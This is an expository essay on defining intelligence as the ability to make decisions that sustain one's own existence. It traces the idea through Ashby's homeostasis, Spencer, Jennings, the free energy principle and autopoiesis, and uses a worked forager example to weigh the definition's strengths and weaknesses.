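# Defining intelligence as the ability to make decisions that sustain one's existence

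## The definition and the ideas it rests on

Intelligence has no agreed definition. Psychologists have mostly tied the word to reasoning, learning and test performance, and computer scientists to achieving goals. Another tradition, rooted in biology and cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), starts from the fact that living things can die but usually keep themselves alive for a time. The survival definition comes from this tradition. It defines intelligence as the ability to make decisions that sustain one's own existence, so a system is intelligent to the degree that its decisions keep it going. On this view a bacterium has some intelligence, but a guided missile has none, even if it steers well, because its decisions don't help it continue to exist.

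This wording doesn't come from any canonical text, but similar definitions exist. Dan Bruiger's *What Is Intelligence in the Context of AGI?* (2021) says that "Biologically, intelligence is the ability to survive." AGI, or artificial general intelligence, means a machine with roughly the breadth of human ability. Legg and Hutter's *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence* (2007) includes two more among its seventy-odd entries. K. Warwick defines intelligence as "the mental ability to sustain successful life", and the psychologist A. Anastasi refers to the abilities "required for survival and advancement within a particular culture". Big Think describes a group of scientists, philosophers and writers who met in a Tuscan church and agreed on a measure that includes "the ability to sustain and enhance life".

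These definitions would rank the same creatures differently, even though they sound alike. Warwick's covers only what is mental, while Anastasi's adds success in society. The Tuscan group's doesn't specify whose life the intelligent thing sustains. Bruiger's doesn't mention decisions, which is an important omission.

### The parts of the wording

A *decision* here is a selection among available responses that depends on the state of the system or its surroundings. It need not be conscious. For example, the single-celled swimmer *Paramecium bursaria* contains green bodies that make oxygen in the light. When the water holds plenty of oxygen, the cell swims freely from a bright region into a dark one. When the oxygen has nearly run out, so that the cell depends on what its green bodies produce, it turns back at the same boundary, so its response there depends on its own condition. The colourless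 relative *Paramecium caudatum*, which gets no oxygen from light, swims into the dark as readily as out of it.

Dependence on state is not enough to make a system intelligent. In *Design for a Brain* (1952), the English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby noted that people had sometimes taken it as a sign of intelligence when a system answers each displacement with a matching return. He offered the pendulum as a refutation, since pushing it to either side produces a force in the opposite direction. The definition therefore needs to require "selection among available responses", which excludes the pendulum because it has one law of motion and no repertoire to select from. Where a repertoire begins is less obvious, since a simple thermostat has exactly two responses, heat on and heat off.

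*Sustain* can mean at least three things. The weakest is to persist, which even a stone does. A stronger sense is to repair damage after it happens, as when blood clots at a wound. Stronger still is active regulation, in which a system opposes a disturbance while it is under way, as when a warm body begins to sweat. The survival definition requires repair or regulation brought about by a decision. This excludes the stone, but also much of what keeps animals and plants alive. The philosopher Herbert Spencer, in *The Principles of Psychology* (1855), pointed out that a tree may live a thousand years and that a tortoise far outlives a dog. The trunk and the shell spare them the need to respond to knocks that less protected organisms "must respond to or die". Because the definition requires decisions, the shell doesn't make the tortoise more intelligent. Lifespan is therefore a poor guide to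 intelligence in this sense, which depends on how much an animal's decisions contribute to its survival.

The word *ability* matters for a similar reason. A capable animal can die in a famine that it had no way to survive. Ashby wrote that a mechanism that steadies the body "promotes, but does not guarantee, survival". One should therefore judge an organism's intelligence by the range of dangers its decisions could get it through, not by whether it is alive today. Bruiger is less strict and calls all living things "tautologically successful, therefore intelligent". That would give no way to say that one organism is more intelligent than another.

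Finally, the definition concerns *one's own* existence. Bruiger writes that an organism's purposes mainly concern its own well-being "or that of its kind", but the two can conflict. A parent that dies defending its young sacrifices its own well-being but may do a great deal for that of its kind. Ashby set aside behaviour that maintains the race and limited his claim to the survival of the individual, as the survival definition does. The boundary of the individual can also be unclear. Ashby observed that when a mechanic with an artificial arm is repairing an engine, one may treat the arm as part of the man or as part of the machinery he is struggling with.

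### Ashby's picture: a region to stay inside

The definition requires a test for existence that an observer can check. Ashby noted that a live horse and a dead one "fetch quite different prices in the market", and looked for a measurable difference between them. He concluded that an animal stays alive only if certain quantities stay within limits. Cutting a man's hair from four inches to one hardly affects his survival, but if his systolic blood pressure drops from 120 millimetres of mercury to 30, he will soon die.

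Ashby called the quantities of the second sort *essential variables*. They are linked, so when a rat's pulse falls to zero, its breathing soon stops, its temperature drops to that of the room and bacteria multiply in its tissues. An experimenter who knows no physiology can find these variables by starting animals of one species in many different states and observing which large changes fade and which grow until the animal has become something very different. Ashby conceded that this method only ranks variables roughly by importance, without a sharp line between essential and inessential, but he thought that was enough.

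The animal's whole condition at time *t* can be represented as a single point, *x(t)*, in a space with one axis for each variable. As the animal's temperature, blood sugar and so on change, the point moves and traces a path. The limits on the essential variables mark out a region of the space, *V*, and the animal is viable while the point is inside it. The animal survives a period if *x(t)* stays in *V* throughout.

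In *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956), Ashby expressed the same idea in terms of sets. The states in which a mouse is alive form a set, *M₁* to *Mₖ*, and *C* is an operation on the mouse, such as the arrival of a cat, that changes its state. The mouse is skilled enough always to survive *C* if *C(M₁)*, *C(M₂)* and the rest are all in this set. This is also the condition for the set to be stable under *C*, so any theorem about stability applies to survival.

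The survival definition also requires a comparison between ways of selecting responses in the same body. If the mouse kept its body but selected its responses in a worse way, such as always freezing, some of the resulting states would no longer be on the list. A measure of intelligence as survival would have to capture roughly the size of that loss across the threats the mouse is likely to meet. Someone would still have to decide which threats count and how heavily to weigh each, since Bruiger's one-line definition specifies neither.

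The point is kept inside the region by *homeostasis*, the physiologist Walter Cannon's term for regulation that holds essential variables within their limits despite disturbance. Ashby's first example was blood sugar, whose concentration should stay between about 0.06 and 0.18 per cent. If it falls below about 0.07 per cent, the adrenal glands release adrenaline, which makes the liver turn its stores into glucose. The fall also increases appetite. If the concentration rises too high, the pancreas secretes more insulin, which makes the liver take glucose out of the blood. Muscle and skin also remove some, and above 0.18 per cent the kidneys pass glucose into the urine.

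Ashby argued that such mechanisms are continuous with ordinary behaviour, though they don't look much like intelligence. Sweating depends partly on the outside world, since it doesn't cool the body when the surrounding air is saturated. A thirsty fish and a thirsty antelope are correcting the same variable, but the fish need only swallow, while the antelope has to search for a river, travel to it and find a way down. A kitten new to an open fire may paw at it or walk into it, whereas an experienced cat sits where its skin stays comfortably warm and moves as the fire flares or dies down. Ashby extended the argument to houses and then to the parts of the motor car, such as the springs and brakes, which limit the stress on human bones.

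From this, Ashby defined a form of behaviour as adaptive if it keeps the essential variables within physiological limits. He was defining *adaptive*, not *intelligent*, and in the same book he argued that machines could show goal-seeking of any complexity while "quite devoid of any 'vital' or 'intelligent' factor". So although he can be called an ancestor of the survival definition, the label "intelligence" came from elsewhere. He also doubted how widely even "adaptive" could be applied. He thought the question of whether the Roman soldier who killed Archimedes was better adapted than Archimedes was "not easily answered", and fell back on the claim that his criterion suits simpler creatures best.

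The cognitive scientist Ezequiel Di Paolo (2006), in a set of lecture slides titled *A framework for adaptive behaviour*, identified a problem with the concept of an essential variable. In Ashby's theory of learning, an organism changes how it behaves when an essential variable leaves its limits. But if the animal survives this, it is unclear in what sense the variable was essential. The blood sugar example may explain part of this, because adrenaline starts to flow at 0.07 per cent, a little before the danger line at 0.06. An organism needs a margin like this and some way of detecting that it has entered it. Ashby's region doesn't include such a margin, because it has only a single boundary between viable and not viable.

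### Spencer, Jennings and the continuity of life and mind

The idea that staying alive and being intelligent are one kind of activity predates Ashby's book by a century. *American Pragmatism, Evolution, and Ethics* (2017) credits Spencer with introducing English readers to the idea that organism and environment interact, and with making "environment" a common word. Spencer reasoned that nobody can find where bodily processes stop and mental ones start, because there is a gradual series from an astronomer's prediction through instinct and reflex to the stimulation of a gland. A formula that covers all intelligence must therefore, on his reasoning, also cover the stimulation of a gland.

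Spencer looked for something that distinguishes the responses of living things from those of lifeless ones. A lump of washing soda fizzes in acid, but the fizzing has nothing to do with preserving the lump. A spider rushes out when something shakes its web gently and stays in when the shaking is violent. If it did the reverse, it would get less food and face more danger. Spencer eventually defined life as "the continuous adjustment of internal relations to external relations".

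He used *A* for a change in the environment and *a* for a further change that it leads to. In a stone, *A* only causes some effect. In an organism, *A* causes an inner change, *C*, and while *A* is leading to *a* outside, *C* leads to *c* inside, where *c* suits *a*. For example, the scent of a stalker reaches a stag (*A*), and a shot is likely to follow (*a*). The scent makes an impression on the stag (*C*), and it bolts (*c*). Because the response fits something that has not happened yet, this is a better account of decision than the pendulum or the thermostat.

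Spencer also held that life comes in degrees, according to how much of its environment an organism can respond to. An organism that responded successfully to every change would enjoy "eternal existence and universal knowledge", which puts perfect survival and perfect knowledge at the top of the same scale. His view combines two separable claims, that inner states match outer conditions and that inner changes help the organism cope with them. Peter Godfrey-Smith's *The question of correspondence* contrasts this view with that of the philosopher John Dewey, who rejected the claim about matching but kept the one about coping, which is all the survival definition needs.

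Half a century after Spencer, the zoologist H. S. Jennings extended the discussion to single cells. Spencer's organism mostly waits for the world to act on it, but Jennings, as quoted by Ashby, emphasized that "it is the movements of the organism that have brought about stimulation". A protozoan that swims into heat, or into water without oxygen, keeps changing course until some movement takes it out of danger. No single turn has to be the right one, and the cell's own condition determines when it stops trying. The cell therefore selects among responses without a nervous system, and this selection tends to keep it alive.

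### Life, cognition and intelligence

The continuity between life, cognition and intelligence is a good reason to study them together, but they are still distinct. Life here means the condition of a system that keeps itself going through its own metabolism. Cognition is the set of processes by which a system takes in, keeps and uses information to guide what it does. Intelligence is an ability that systems can have to different degrees, and on most accounts it is narrower than cognition. Ashby's antelope shows all three. Its tissues pass water into the blood as it dries out, which is part of being alive. Its cognition includes seeing and smelling its surroundings, and it may also remember where the river lies. If its usual path is blocked and it works out another, most people would start to call it intelligent.

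Participants in the debate constantly conflate life, cognition and intelligence. Some theories behind the survival definition, including autopoiesis (the theory of living things as self-producing systems), are primarily about life or cognition, and evidence that a bacterium is cognitive is not by itself evidence that it is intelligent. Spencer added a condition for intelligence in a later book, *First Principles*, where he wrote that it arises when the outer relations to which the inner ones are adjusted "become numerous, complex". Bruiger sets no such threshold. He says that reflexes and instincts are inflexible, but that insofar as they serve the organism "they are no less intelligent for that".

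### How to judge a definition

It is hard to say what would show that Bruiger is wrong about reflexes. The philosopher Rudolf Carnap met the same difficulty in the 1950s with the word "probability", and his method for handling it is useful here. He called it *explication*, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact and useful one. Because the everyday concept is inexact, he held that asking whether a replacement is right or wrong "makes no good sense", and that one can only ask whether it is satisfactory and whether it is more satisfactory than its rivals. Joseph Chen (2026) applies explication to intelligence in *On the universal definition of intelligence*.

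Carnap gave four criteria for the new concept. It should be *similar* to the old one, usable in most cases where people used the old one, though it may differ considerably. It should be *exact*, with rules of use clear enough to connect it to the rest of science. It should be *fruitful*, which for an empirical concept means it helps state general laws. And it should be as *simple* as the other three criteria allow.

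The criteria can conflict, as Carnap's own example of "fish" shows. The word once covered whales, seals and everything else that lived in the sea. Zoologists replaced it with a narrower concept that excludes mammals, giving up some similarity to the old one because they could say more about the narrower group. A defender of the survival definition can appeal to this precedent. If the definition includes bacteria and excludes some impressive machines, it is less similar to the ordinary concept of intelligence, but a large enough gain in fruitfulness could justify the difference.

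Chen also recounts Carnap's finding that people who disagreed about probability were not all explicating the same concept. Some meant the degree to which evidence confirms a claim, others meant a long-run frequency, and no broader concept covered both. "Intelligence" may well also refer to two separate everyday concepts, being good at staying alive and being good at working things out. If so, part of the dispute over intelligence is about which one the speaker had in mind.

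Some definitions are still more useful than others. Chen imagines someone who defines intelligence as the time it takes to run 100 metres. This definition is exact and simple, and no experiment could refute it, because it only stipulates how its author will use a word. But it is useless, because it doesn't help people learn what they wanted to know when they asked who was intelligent. The survival definition could have a milder form of this problem. Biologists already call organisms that keep their essential variables in bounds "viable" or "adaptive". If "intelligent" applied to the same organisms to the same degree, there would be little reason to adopt the definition, even though it would not be false.

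## The case for defining intelligence by survival

People who define intelligence by survival think "intelligent" is the right word for organisms that can sustain themselves, even though biologists may already have the word "viable". In their view, a bacterium finding food and a person solving a problem are exercising the same basic ability. Bruiger adds that people formed the concept of intelligence by comparing organisms, first each other and then animals. If the concept is cut off from biology, he thinks, there may be "no consistent basis for a definition". He compares this with flight, which engineers had to think about separately from flapping wings to build aeroplanes, though an aeroplane still serves a creature's wish to travel.

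This is also why Bruiger counts reflexes as intelligent. In stable conditions, natural selection favours automatic behaviour that does one job reliably and efficiently. General problem-solving is useful mainly when conditions keep changing, and it needs a lot of brain tissue, which takes a lot of energy to maintain. In a stable environment, a reflex may therefore be a better way to stay alive than thought.

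The neuroscientist Antonio Damasio reached a similar view through his work on feeling and consciousness. In *How Do We Make Sense of the Meaning of Consciousness?*, an excerpt from his 2021 book *Feeling & Knowing*, he calls bacteria "remarkably" intelligent, though he believes they have no minds. He distinguishes explicit intelligence, which uses reasoning and creativity, from non-explicit intelligence. Explicit intelligence works on images, his word for the sensory patterns that fill a mind. Non-explicit intelligence consists of molecular processes that run an organism's life "according to the dictates of homeostasis", and nobody can observe it by introspection. Humans have both types, while bacteria have only the non-explicit type. *Book Excerpt from Feeling & Knowing* adds that the earliest organisms could sense a molecule or another organism without forming an image of it, and "responded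 intelligently to what they sensed".

He still seems to hold this view. Nautilus' *Does Consciousness Require a Body?* (2026), an interview about his new book *Natural Intelligence & the Logic of Consciousness*, reports that the book credits bacteria and plants with natural intelligence. In the interview, Damasio says that bacteria are "self-regulated without having a self". But *Maybe Consciousness Is Not That Hard* (Cooperman, 2026) quotes him describing intelligence as "the efficiency with which we pair feelings with thoughts and memory". A bacterium can't do this, because on his account feelings require a nervous system. The "we" suggests that he had human intelligence in mind, so the two statements may be compatible. Still, Damasio only partly supports the survival definition, because he holds that intelligence grew out of the regulation of life, which is different from measuring all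 intelligence by survival.

The Tuscan group came closer to the survival definition. It met in October 2024, according to *The many kinds of intelligence*, a page by the meeting's host, The Island of Knowledge, although the published accounts date from 2025. The physicist Marcelo Gleiser, who hosted the meeting, gives the group's full wording in Big Think's *The case for expanding the definition of intelligence*: intelligence is the ability of a cell, plant, mind or civilization "to perceive, adapt, relate, and react within its context to ensure its viability". Because "its viability" refers to the viability of the intelligent thing itself, this wording is much closer to the survival definition than the group's talk of sustaining life in general.

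The most important argument from the meeting, as reported in Nautilus' *What Is Intelligence?* (2025), came from the philosopher Evan Thompson, whose enactivism treats cognition as something living bodies do. He said that living intelligence is less about solving problems than about defining them. Living things have problems because they need to keep on living. The neuroscientist Peter Tse objected that people have no way of knowing what other animals think or want, let alone plants. *What Is Intelligence?* comes to the view that people are intelligent if their participation "keeps the system healthy", where the system is all life on the planet. This standard differs from individual survival, since an animal can do well for itself while damaging the system around it.

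These writers rely on three arguments, which are easier to assess separately.

### A goal that no observer assigns

1. Behaviour is intelligent only in relation to some goal.
2. If an observer picks the goal, the verdict depends partly on the observer.
3. An organism works to keep itself in existence whether or not anyone is watching.
4. Therefore, judging its decisions by whether they sustain it gives a verdict that depends on the organism and its surroundings, and not on an observer.

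The most careful version comes from Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, although their subject is meaningful information, not intelligence. Economists often call information useful if it helps someone achieve a goal such as profit, so tomorrow's share prices are useful to a trader. Kolchinsky and Wolpert object that this captures what the information means to the scientist who ascribed the goal, rather than to the system itself. Another approach bases meaning on evolutionary history. A frog snaps at small black spots because the ones its ancestors saw were usually flies. But this wouldn't work for an organism built from scratch, which has no ancestors. Kolchinsky and Wolpert call self-maintenance a "fundamentally intrinsic goal" because it doesn't depend on an observer or on evolutionary history.

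The definition still depends partly on the observer's choices, though. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's measures of meaningful information depend on where one draws the line between the system and its environment, on the starting conditions and on the period one looks at. For humans, they suggest that the period could be anything from about 100 milliseconds, the fastest reaction time, to about 100 years. The choice of period can change whether a decision counts as good. For example, running across a road to escape a dog may help someone survive the next ten seconds but get them killed within twenty if a car is coming. Kolchinsky and Wolpert discuss choosing these settings "objectively", by finding the ones that maximize their measures.

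Another weakness of the argument is that it shows survival is one goal nobody had to assign, while its supporters need it to be the only one. Bruiger himself concedes that a conscious person's tasks are not necessarily those of the biological organism.

### One problem for every species

1. A definition for all species shouldn't favour the senses, limbs or motives of any one of them.
2. People design intelligence tests around human senses, limbs and motives.
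3. Every organism has to stay alive.
4. Therefore, survival is a fairer standard for comparing species than such tests are.

The second premise is hard to dispute. As Bruiger points out, humans set both the tasks and the rewards when they test animals. If survival is the standard, there is no need for a maze or a puzzle box. Chen's example is bird migration, which counts as intelligent by this standard because it takes the bird to a state better for survival or reproduction. *Evolution, Future of AI, and Singularity* (2025) takes a similar approach and accepts that it "may blur the line between intelligence and life itself", but regards this as useful.

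The argument is weakest where it moves from a shared problem to a shared standard. A bacterium may have to find sugar within minutes, while a migrating bird has to cross a sea, and the argument offers no way to compare the two achievements. Bruiger makes comparison harder by holding that every living species is by definition smart enough for its current niche, which would give all species the same mark.

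*Evaluating Intelligence via Trial and Error* (Zhan, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) proposes a common scale called the Survival Game. Members of a species queue outside a room, and each goes in and answers a question. Anyone who answers wrongly vanishes. The score, *X*, is the number who fail before one answers correctly, and a lower average and variance of *X* mean more intelligence. The score can be calculated for any species, but the paper also applies it to any task, including classifying pictures. Someone has to choose the task, so the measure again depends on a human standard. The original game also measures how a population fares, because the species passes if a single member survives. The survival definition concerns individuals, so it would count each one that vanished as having done badly.

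### Why anything matters

1. An agent has intelligence of its own only if some outcomes are better or worse for it.
2. Outcomes are better or worse for an agent only if it has something to lose.
3. Living things can lose their existence, and they have to act to keep it.
4. Therefore, the need to survive is what gives living things an intelligence of their own.

Thompson's remark about problems sums up this argument. Bruiger supports it by pointing out that a trainer can reward a dog with food only because the dog already has needs, so the reward's value comes from the dog, not the trainer. Damasio's example is a person running out of air, who doesn't need to be told that air is a goal. The brainstem detects the lack of oxygen and makes the person race about and gasp, which may lead to air. Thompson and Bruiger both conclude that nothing matters to today's machines.

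This may be the most interesting of the three arguments, because a definition that takes an agent's goals as given doesn't explain why the agent should care about any of them. But the argument is about where goals come from, while the survival definition is meant to measure intelligence. People cook because they need food to survive, but they don't judge a chef's skill by how long the customers live. Someone could accept every premise of the argument and still think intelligence is better measured in some other way.

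### A forager with two kinds of food

A made-up example shows what it means for decisions to sustain an animal. Suppose a small forager starts each day with no reserves. It needs 3 units of food to survive a mild night and 6 to survive a cold one, and the two kinds of night are equally likely. Each afternoon it senses which kind is coming, then chooses between a safe food that always gives 4 units and a risky food that gives 0 or 8 with equal chance.

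| How it chooses | Survives a mild night | Survives a cold night | Survives an average night | Survives ten nights | Mean daily intake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always safe | 100% | 0% | 50% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Always risky | 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.1% | 4 |
| Safe if mild, risky if cold | 100% | 50% | 75% | 5.6% | 4 |
| Risky if mild, safe if cold | 50% | 0% | 25% | 0.0001% | 4 |

All four foragers find the same amount of food on average, so they would score equally on a measure of average intake. But the one that chooses by need is about 58 times as likely to survive ten nights as one that always makes the same choice. The forager in the last row senses the weather equally well but does the opposite of what it should, so it would be better off ignoring the weather.

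The rule "risky if cold" could be a fixed, innate reflex, and it would work just as well as if the forager had reasoned it out. This is Bruiger's point about reflexes. However, the example doesn't count against every rival definition, because someone who defines intelligence as the ability to achieve goals could set survival as the goal and get the same ranking.

### The free energy version

Roachford (2023) defines intelligence as a thing's "adaptive capacity" to accomplish its "goal" of existence. He derives this definition, which appears in *Ensoul*, his proposal for building self-organizing technologies, from the free energy principle. The neuroscientist Karl Friston first proposed the principle to explain the brain and later extended it to living and non-living things. *On Bayesian Mechanics* (2022) presents it as a mathematical account of what existing involves for any system, including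 what makes the system the kind of thing it is.

Anything that lasts keeps returning to a fairly small range of conditions. A fish is nearly always in water, and a person's body temperature is nearly always close to 37 degrees. The theory calls a condition outside the usual range surprising because it is improbable for that kind of thing, whether or not the thing can feel surprise. To keep existing, a thing has to avoid such conditions.

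Surprise is hard to calculate directly, because the same sensation can have many possible causes. The theory therefore uses another quantity, free energy, which is easier to calculate and is never smaller than the surprise. *Constructed Reality, Contested Priors* (2026) gives the formula, here in slightly simpler notation:

$$F = \mathrm{KL}[Q(s)\,\|\,P(s \mid o)] - \log P(o)$$

Here *o* is what the organism senses and *s* is the hidden cause of that sensation. *P* is the organism's model of how probable each combination of cause and sensation is, and *Q(s)* is its current guess about the cause. The first term measures how far this guess is from the best one the model allows, and is never negative. The second term, −log *P(o)*, is the surprise, which is larger for less probable sensations.

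Suppose a lizard's model gives warm skin a probability of 0.9 and cold skin a probability of 0.01. With natural logarithms, the surprise is about 0.1 when its skin is warm and 4.6 when it is cold. A cold lizard can reduce the first term by working out that it is in the shade, but it has to move into the sun to reduce the surprise. Perception and action therefore both lower free energy, but the action is what keeps the lizard alive. The lizard needn't do any arithmetic, since *On Bayesian Mechanics* describes only systems that "look as if they have beliefs".

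Roachford grades a thing's intelligence by how close it can come to death in a particular way and still restore itself to health. It may recover well from cold but badly from thirst, so its intelligence has several dimensions. If it gets better at recovering from one kind of stress, it has learned.

His argument that existence is the goal of everything is weaker, because it doesn't rule out that many things last without having any goal. He reasons that anything that exists must behave in ways that allow it to exist. If existence is its goal, this behaviour measures its intelligence; if not, it measures its incompetence. He says only the first option fits what people mean by intelligence. But the second option is wrong, because if a stone has no goal of lasting, then lasting is neither a success nor a failure for it.

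Roachford accepts that even fundamental particles have intelligence to a minimal degree. The survival definition excludes them because it requires decisions, and a particle doesn't select among available responses. The free energy principle can't supply this requirement because it is supposed to apply to anything that persists, whether or not it makes decisions. But it adds a more detailed account of how an organism could stay inside Ashby's region of viable states by acting on what it senses.

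Roachford also denies that a war hero who dies to save his team is incompetent. He says the observer should look at the team instead, just as one wouldn't call skin cells incompetent for dying to protect the body. But if an observer may switch from the individual to the group after seeing who died, the verdict depends on the observer again, which the first argument was meant to prevent.

### The charge of tautology

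Bruiger holds that living things succeed by definition and are therefore intelligent. But if being alive is enough to make something intelligent, then it is circular to say that an animal survived because it was intelligent.

Evolutionary biology has had the same problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that whether "the survival of the fittest" explains anything depends on what "fitness" means. If the fittest are simply the ones that survive, the phrase explains nothing. Mills and Beatty, in *The Propensity Interpretation of Fitness* (1979), proposed that fitness is a propensity to survive and reproduce, which an organism has regardless of what actually happens to it. In a standard example, two identical twins are equally fit even though lightning happens to kill one and the other goes on to have children.

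The survival definition can use the same solution, because it defines intelligence as an ability. A forager that always picks the safe food will survive ten nights if all ten happen to be mild. It is alive, but its decisions gave it only a one-in-a-thousand chance of surviving, so on this reading it isn't very intelligent. That claim could have been false, so the definition is no longer a tautology. However, this reading requires dropping Bruiger's "therefore", since a living thing could now have very little intelligence.

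A defender can then grade intelligence by the range of disturbances that an organism could survive. This allows comparisons, at least between organisms that face similar dangers. It also fits Roachford's idea that each kind of stress is a separate chance to show intelligence. But an organism might also survive many disturbances because it was lucky or because it is tough.

### Luck, toughness and skill

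Luck is the easier problem, but looking only at survivors doesn't solve it. Suppose a population starts with equal numbers of skilled foragers, which choose food according to need, and unskilled ones, which always choose the safe food. After ten nights, the skilled survivors will outnumber the lucky, unskilled ones by about 58 to one. But if the population starts with a thousand unskilled foragers for every skilled one, the lucky survivors will outnumber the skilled ones by about 17 to one. A long life is therefore good evidence of skill only if skill was reasonably common at the start. Counting the deaths among many animals that choose in the same way gives better evidence.

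Repeated survival doesn't distinguish intelligence from toughness, because a tough animal also survives again and again. In *An Introduction to Cybernetics*, Ashby treated toughness and skill as two forms of defence. Genes give humans a brain and give the tortoise a shell, which Ashby called a "simple passive block". A fencer, by contrast, has to watch his opponent and gain information to parry. If he succeeds, his blood volume stays normal, "much as if the duel had not occurred". Someone who looked only at his essential variables, such as blood volume, couldn't tell whether he was a good fencer or was wearing armour.

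Grading intelligence by recovery from near death can also favor the person who made worse decisions. Ashby's skilled hunter gets through hard times with his liver and tissues "never taken to extremes", while an unskilled hunter may starve for weeks and then recover. The unskilled hunter has given a more dramatic display of what Roachford measures. Roachford could reply that the skilled hunter might also have recovered if he had starved, but that would depend largely on his liver and not on his hunting.

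One therefore needs a test of whether an organism survives because of the information it has about its surroundings, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert provide one. They start with many examples of a system in its environment and measure how well the systems hold together after a certain time. Then they imagine breaking the link between each system and its particular environment, and measure again. If the systems do worse, the information they had about their environment was helping them to exist.

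In their examples, swapping rocks between fields doesn't make them more likely to crumble within a year. Hurricanes moved to other places with warm sea and cool air are about as likely to be intact an hour later. But birds that have hidden food are more likely to die if they are moved to a random part of the forest, because they can't find the food. All three persist, but only the birds depend on information to do so. The value of information can also be negative, as with a mutant bacterium that senses food and swims away from it.

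The test also works on the made-up forager. Scrambling its sense of the coming weather lowers its chance of surviving a night from 75% to 50% if it chooses by need, but leaves that chance at 50% if it always picks the safe food. *The Physics of Life* (2025) describes a similar test, in which researchers added noise to a model forager's senses. At first the noise did not affect survival, so some of what the forager sensed was of no use to it. Beyond a certain point, more noise lowered survival.

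This separates a shell from a parry fairly well, but it doesn't quite isolate decisions. If hares that are white where there is snow and brown where there isn't were shuffled between habitats, more would die, so their coats would count as useful information even though no hare decided anything. Kolchinsky and Wolpert's second measure counts only information that a system acquires from its environment during the period under study. A fixed coat colour would presumably score zero on it, but so would the bird's memory of where it hid food before the period began, and most people would call using that memory intelligent.

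*Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) defines intelligence in a way that excludes mere toughness. It counts robustness, along with prediction and control, as something intelligence improves, but only if the system acquires and uses internal structure that helps it act, so a thick shell wouldn't qualify. However, this is no longer purely a survival definition, because an organism could be intelligent by predicting well even if its predictions did nothing for its survival.

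The forager's score also depends on where it lives. If the safe food gave 6 units instead of 4, a forager that always chose it would survive every night, and sensing the weather wouldn't improve its score. The animal with the better senses would be as able as before, but a test in that environment couldn't detect its advantage. Someone would have to choose poorer environments and test both animals there as well.

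## Autopoiesis and the view that living is already cognition

An observer can use Ashby's limits to check whether an animal is still alive, but must assume that it remains the same animal over time. A living thing constantly replaces its matter, so it isn't obvious what its decisions keep in existence. In the early 1970s the Chilean biologists Humberto Maturana and Francisco Varela proposed an answer, which they called *autopoiesis*, from the Greek for self-production. Maturana had claimed before they coined the word that anything alive is already cognitive.

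### How a cell produces itself

A single cell is the clearest example. Its membrane, a thin fatty layer, lets in sugar and other raw materials. Enzymes inside the cell break these down for energy and build new molecules from them, including more enzymes, which keep the reactions running, and fats for the membrane. The membrane keeps the enzymes and half-finished products close enough together to react. If it bursts, they drift apart and the reactions stop. If the reactions stop first, nothing repairs the membrane and it eventually breaks up.

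Autopoiesis explains how a cell can stay the same while almost everything in it changes. According to the chemist Pier Luigi Luisi, the cell regenerates from within its own boundary whatever its metabolism uses up.

Maturana and Varela (1980), in *Autopoiesis and Cognition*, define an autopoietic system as a network of processes that produces components which keep regenerating that network and make the system a distinct unit with a boundary. A car isn't autopoietic, because its parts are made in factories and not by its own running. A crystal isn't either, because it is defined by how its parts are arranged, not how they arise. The definition doesn't depend on any particular chemistry. Varela, Maturana and Uribe (1974), in *Autopoiesis*, presented the idea using a computer model of a minimal case.

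The theory distinguishes a system's *organization*, the relations that make it the kind of thing it is, from its *structure*, the parts that realize those relations at a given moment. A cell can replace every part and still be the same cell, but if it loses its organization, it no longer exists. Maturana and Varela therefore described an autopoietic system as a homeostatic machine that keeps its own organization constant.

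Bich and Arnellos (2012), in *Autopoiesis, Autonomy, and Organizational Biology*, argue that the theory of autopoiesis is incompatible with Ashby's, though it may seem only to add one essential variable, because Ashby describes changes of state in parts that persist, while the parts of a cell are lost and replaced. A parked car keeps its engine, but most cells that stop working soon fall apart, so a cell has to keep working to have any parts to regulate.

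### Why Maturana called living things cognitive

Maturana (1970), in *Biology of Cognition*, wrote that "living as a process is a process of cognition". He applied this to all organisms, with or without a nervous system. By his definition, a system is cognitive if its organization gives it a range of interactions in which it can act "with relevance to the maintenance of itself".

Maturana's reasoning starts from the cell's circular organization. The cell's processes keep bringing it back to the same kind of state, but each step needs something from outside, such as more sugar. The cell can therefore continue only if the same kinds of interaction happen again. Maturana called this a prediction. If it comes true, the cell carries on and makes the same prediction again, and if it doesn't, the cell disintegrates. The prediction is about a class of events rather than a particular one, since any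 molecule of the right sugar will do.

This is a very weak sense of "prediction". One could say that a key predicts a lock in much the same way. The main difference is that a cell stops being a cell when its predictions fail, whereas a key would still be a key in a world without locks. Most of the later dispute is about whether this difference is enough to make the cell cognitive, or only fragile.

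Maturana thought that a nervous system widens cognition but doesn't create it. A microbe responds to physical events, such as the arrival of a molecule. When a cat sees a bird, light changes many separate cells in its eyes, and the cat responds to the relations between those changes.

Maturana published this essay as a report of the Biological Computer Laboratory in Illinois, which the cyberneticist Heinz von Foerster had founded. According to *Plural Embodiment(s) of Mind* (Ceruti and Damiano, 2018), von Foerster saw cognition as the activity of surviving in a changing, "hostile" environment, and he redefined computation as any operation that a living system performs to preserve itself. His view of cognition would be very close to the survival definition if "cognition" were replaced with "intelligence".

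### Where the theory differs from the survival definition

Autopoiesis is all or nothing, so a bacterium is as autopoietic as a person. Maturana allows cognitive domains to differ in size, so a cat can deal with more than a microbe can. But he doesn't say how to measure the difference, and his definition gives no reason to call a cat that escapes a fox more cognitive than a slightly slower one that is caught. The survival definition is supposed to make this kind of comparison.

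The theory also did without purposes. Maturana and Varela thought that people mention a machine's purpose because it helps a listener to imagine the machine. Someone who hears that a device is for washing clothes can guess a lot about how it works. They held that the purpose belongs to this description and not to the device, and that the same is true of organisms. In the chapter *Dispensability of Teleonomy* of their book, they argued that notions of purpose are unnecessary for understanding how living things are organized. The cyberneticist Stafford Beer welcomed this in his preface as "the destruction of teleology", or explanation by purposes. Maturana had been less strict in 1970, when he wrote that the "function" of the circular organization was to maintain itself.

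If they were right, survival would be only what an observer sees while the circular process continues, and Kolchinsky and Wolpert would be wrong to treat it as the goal that no observer has to assign.

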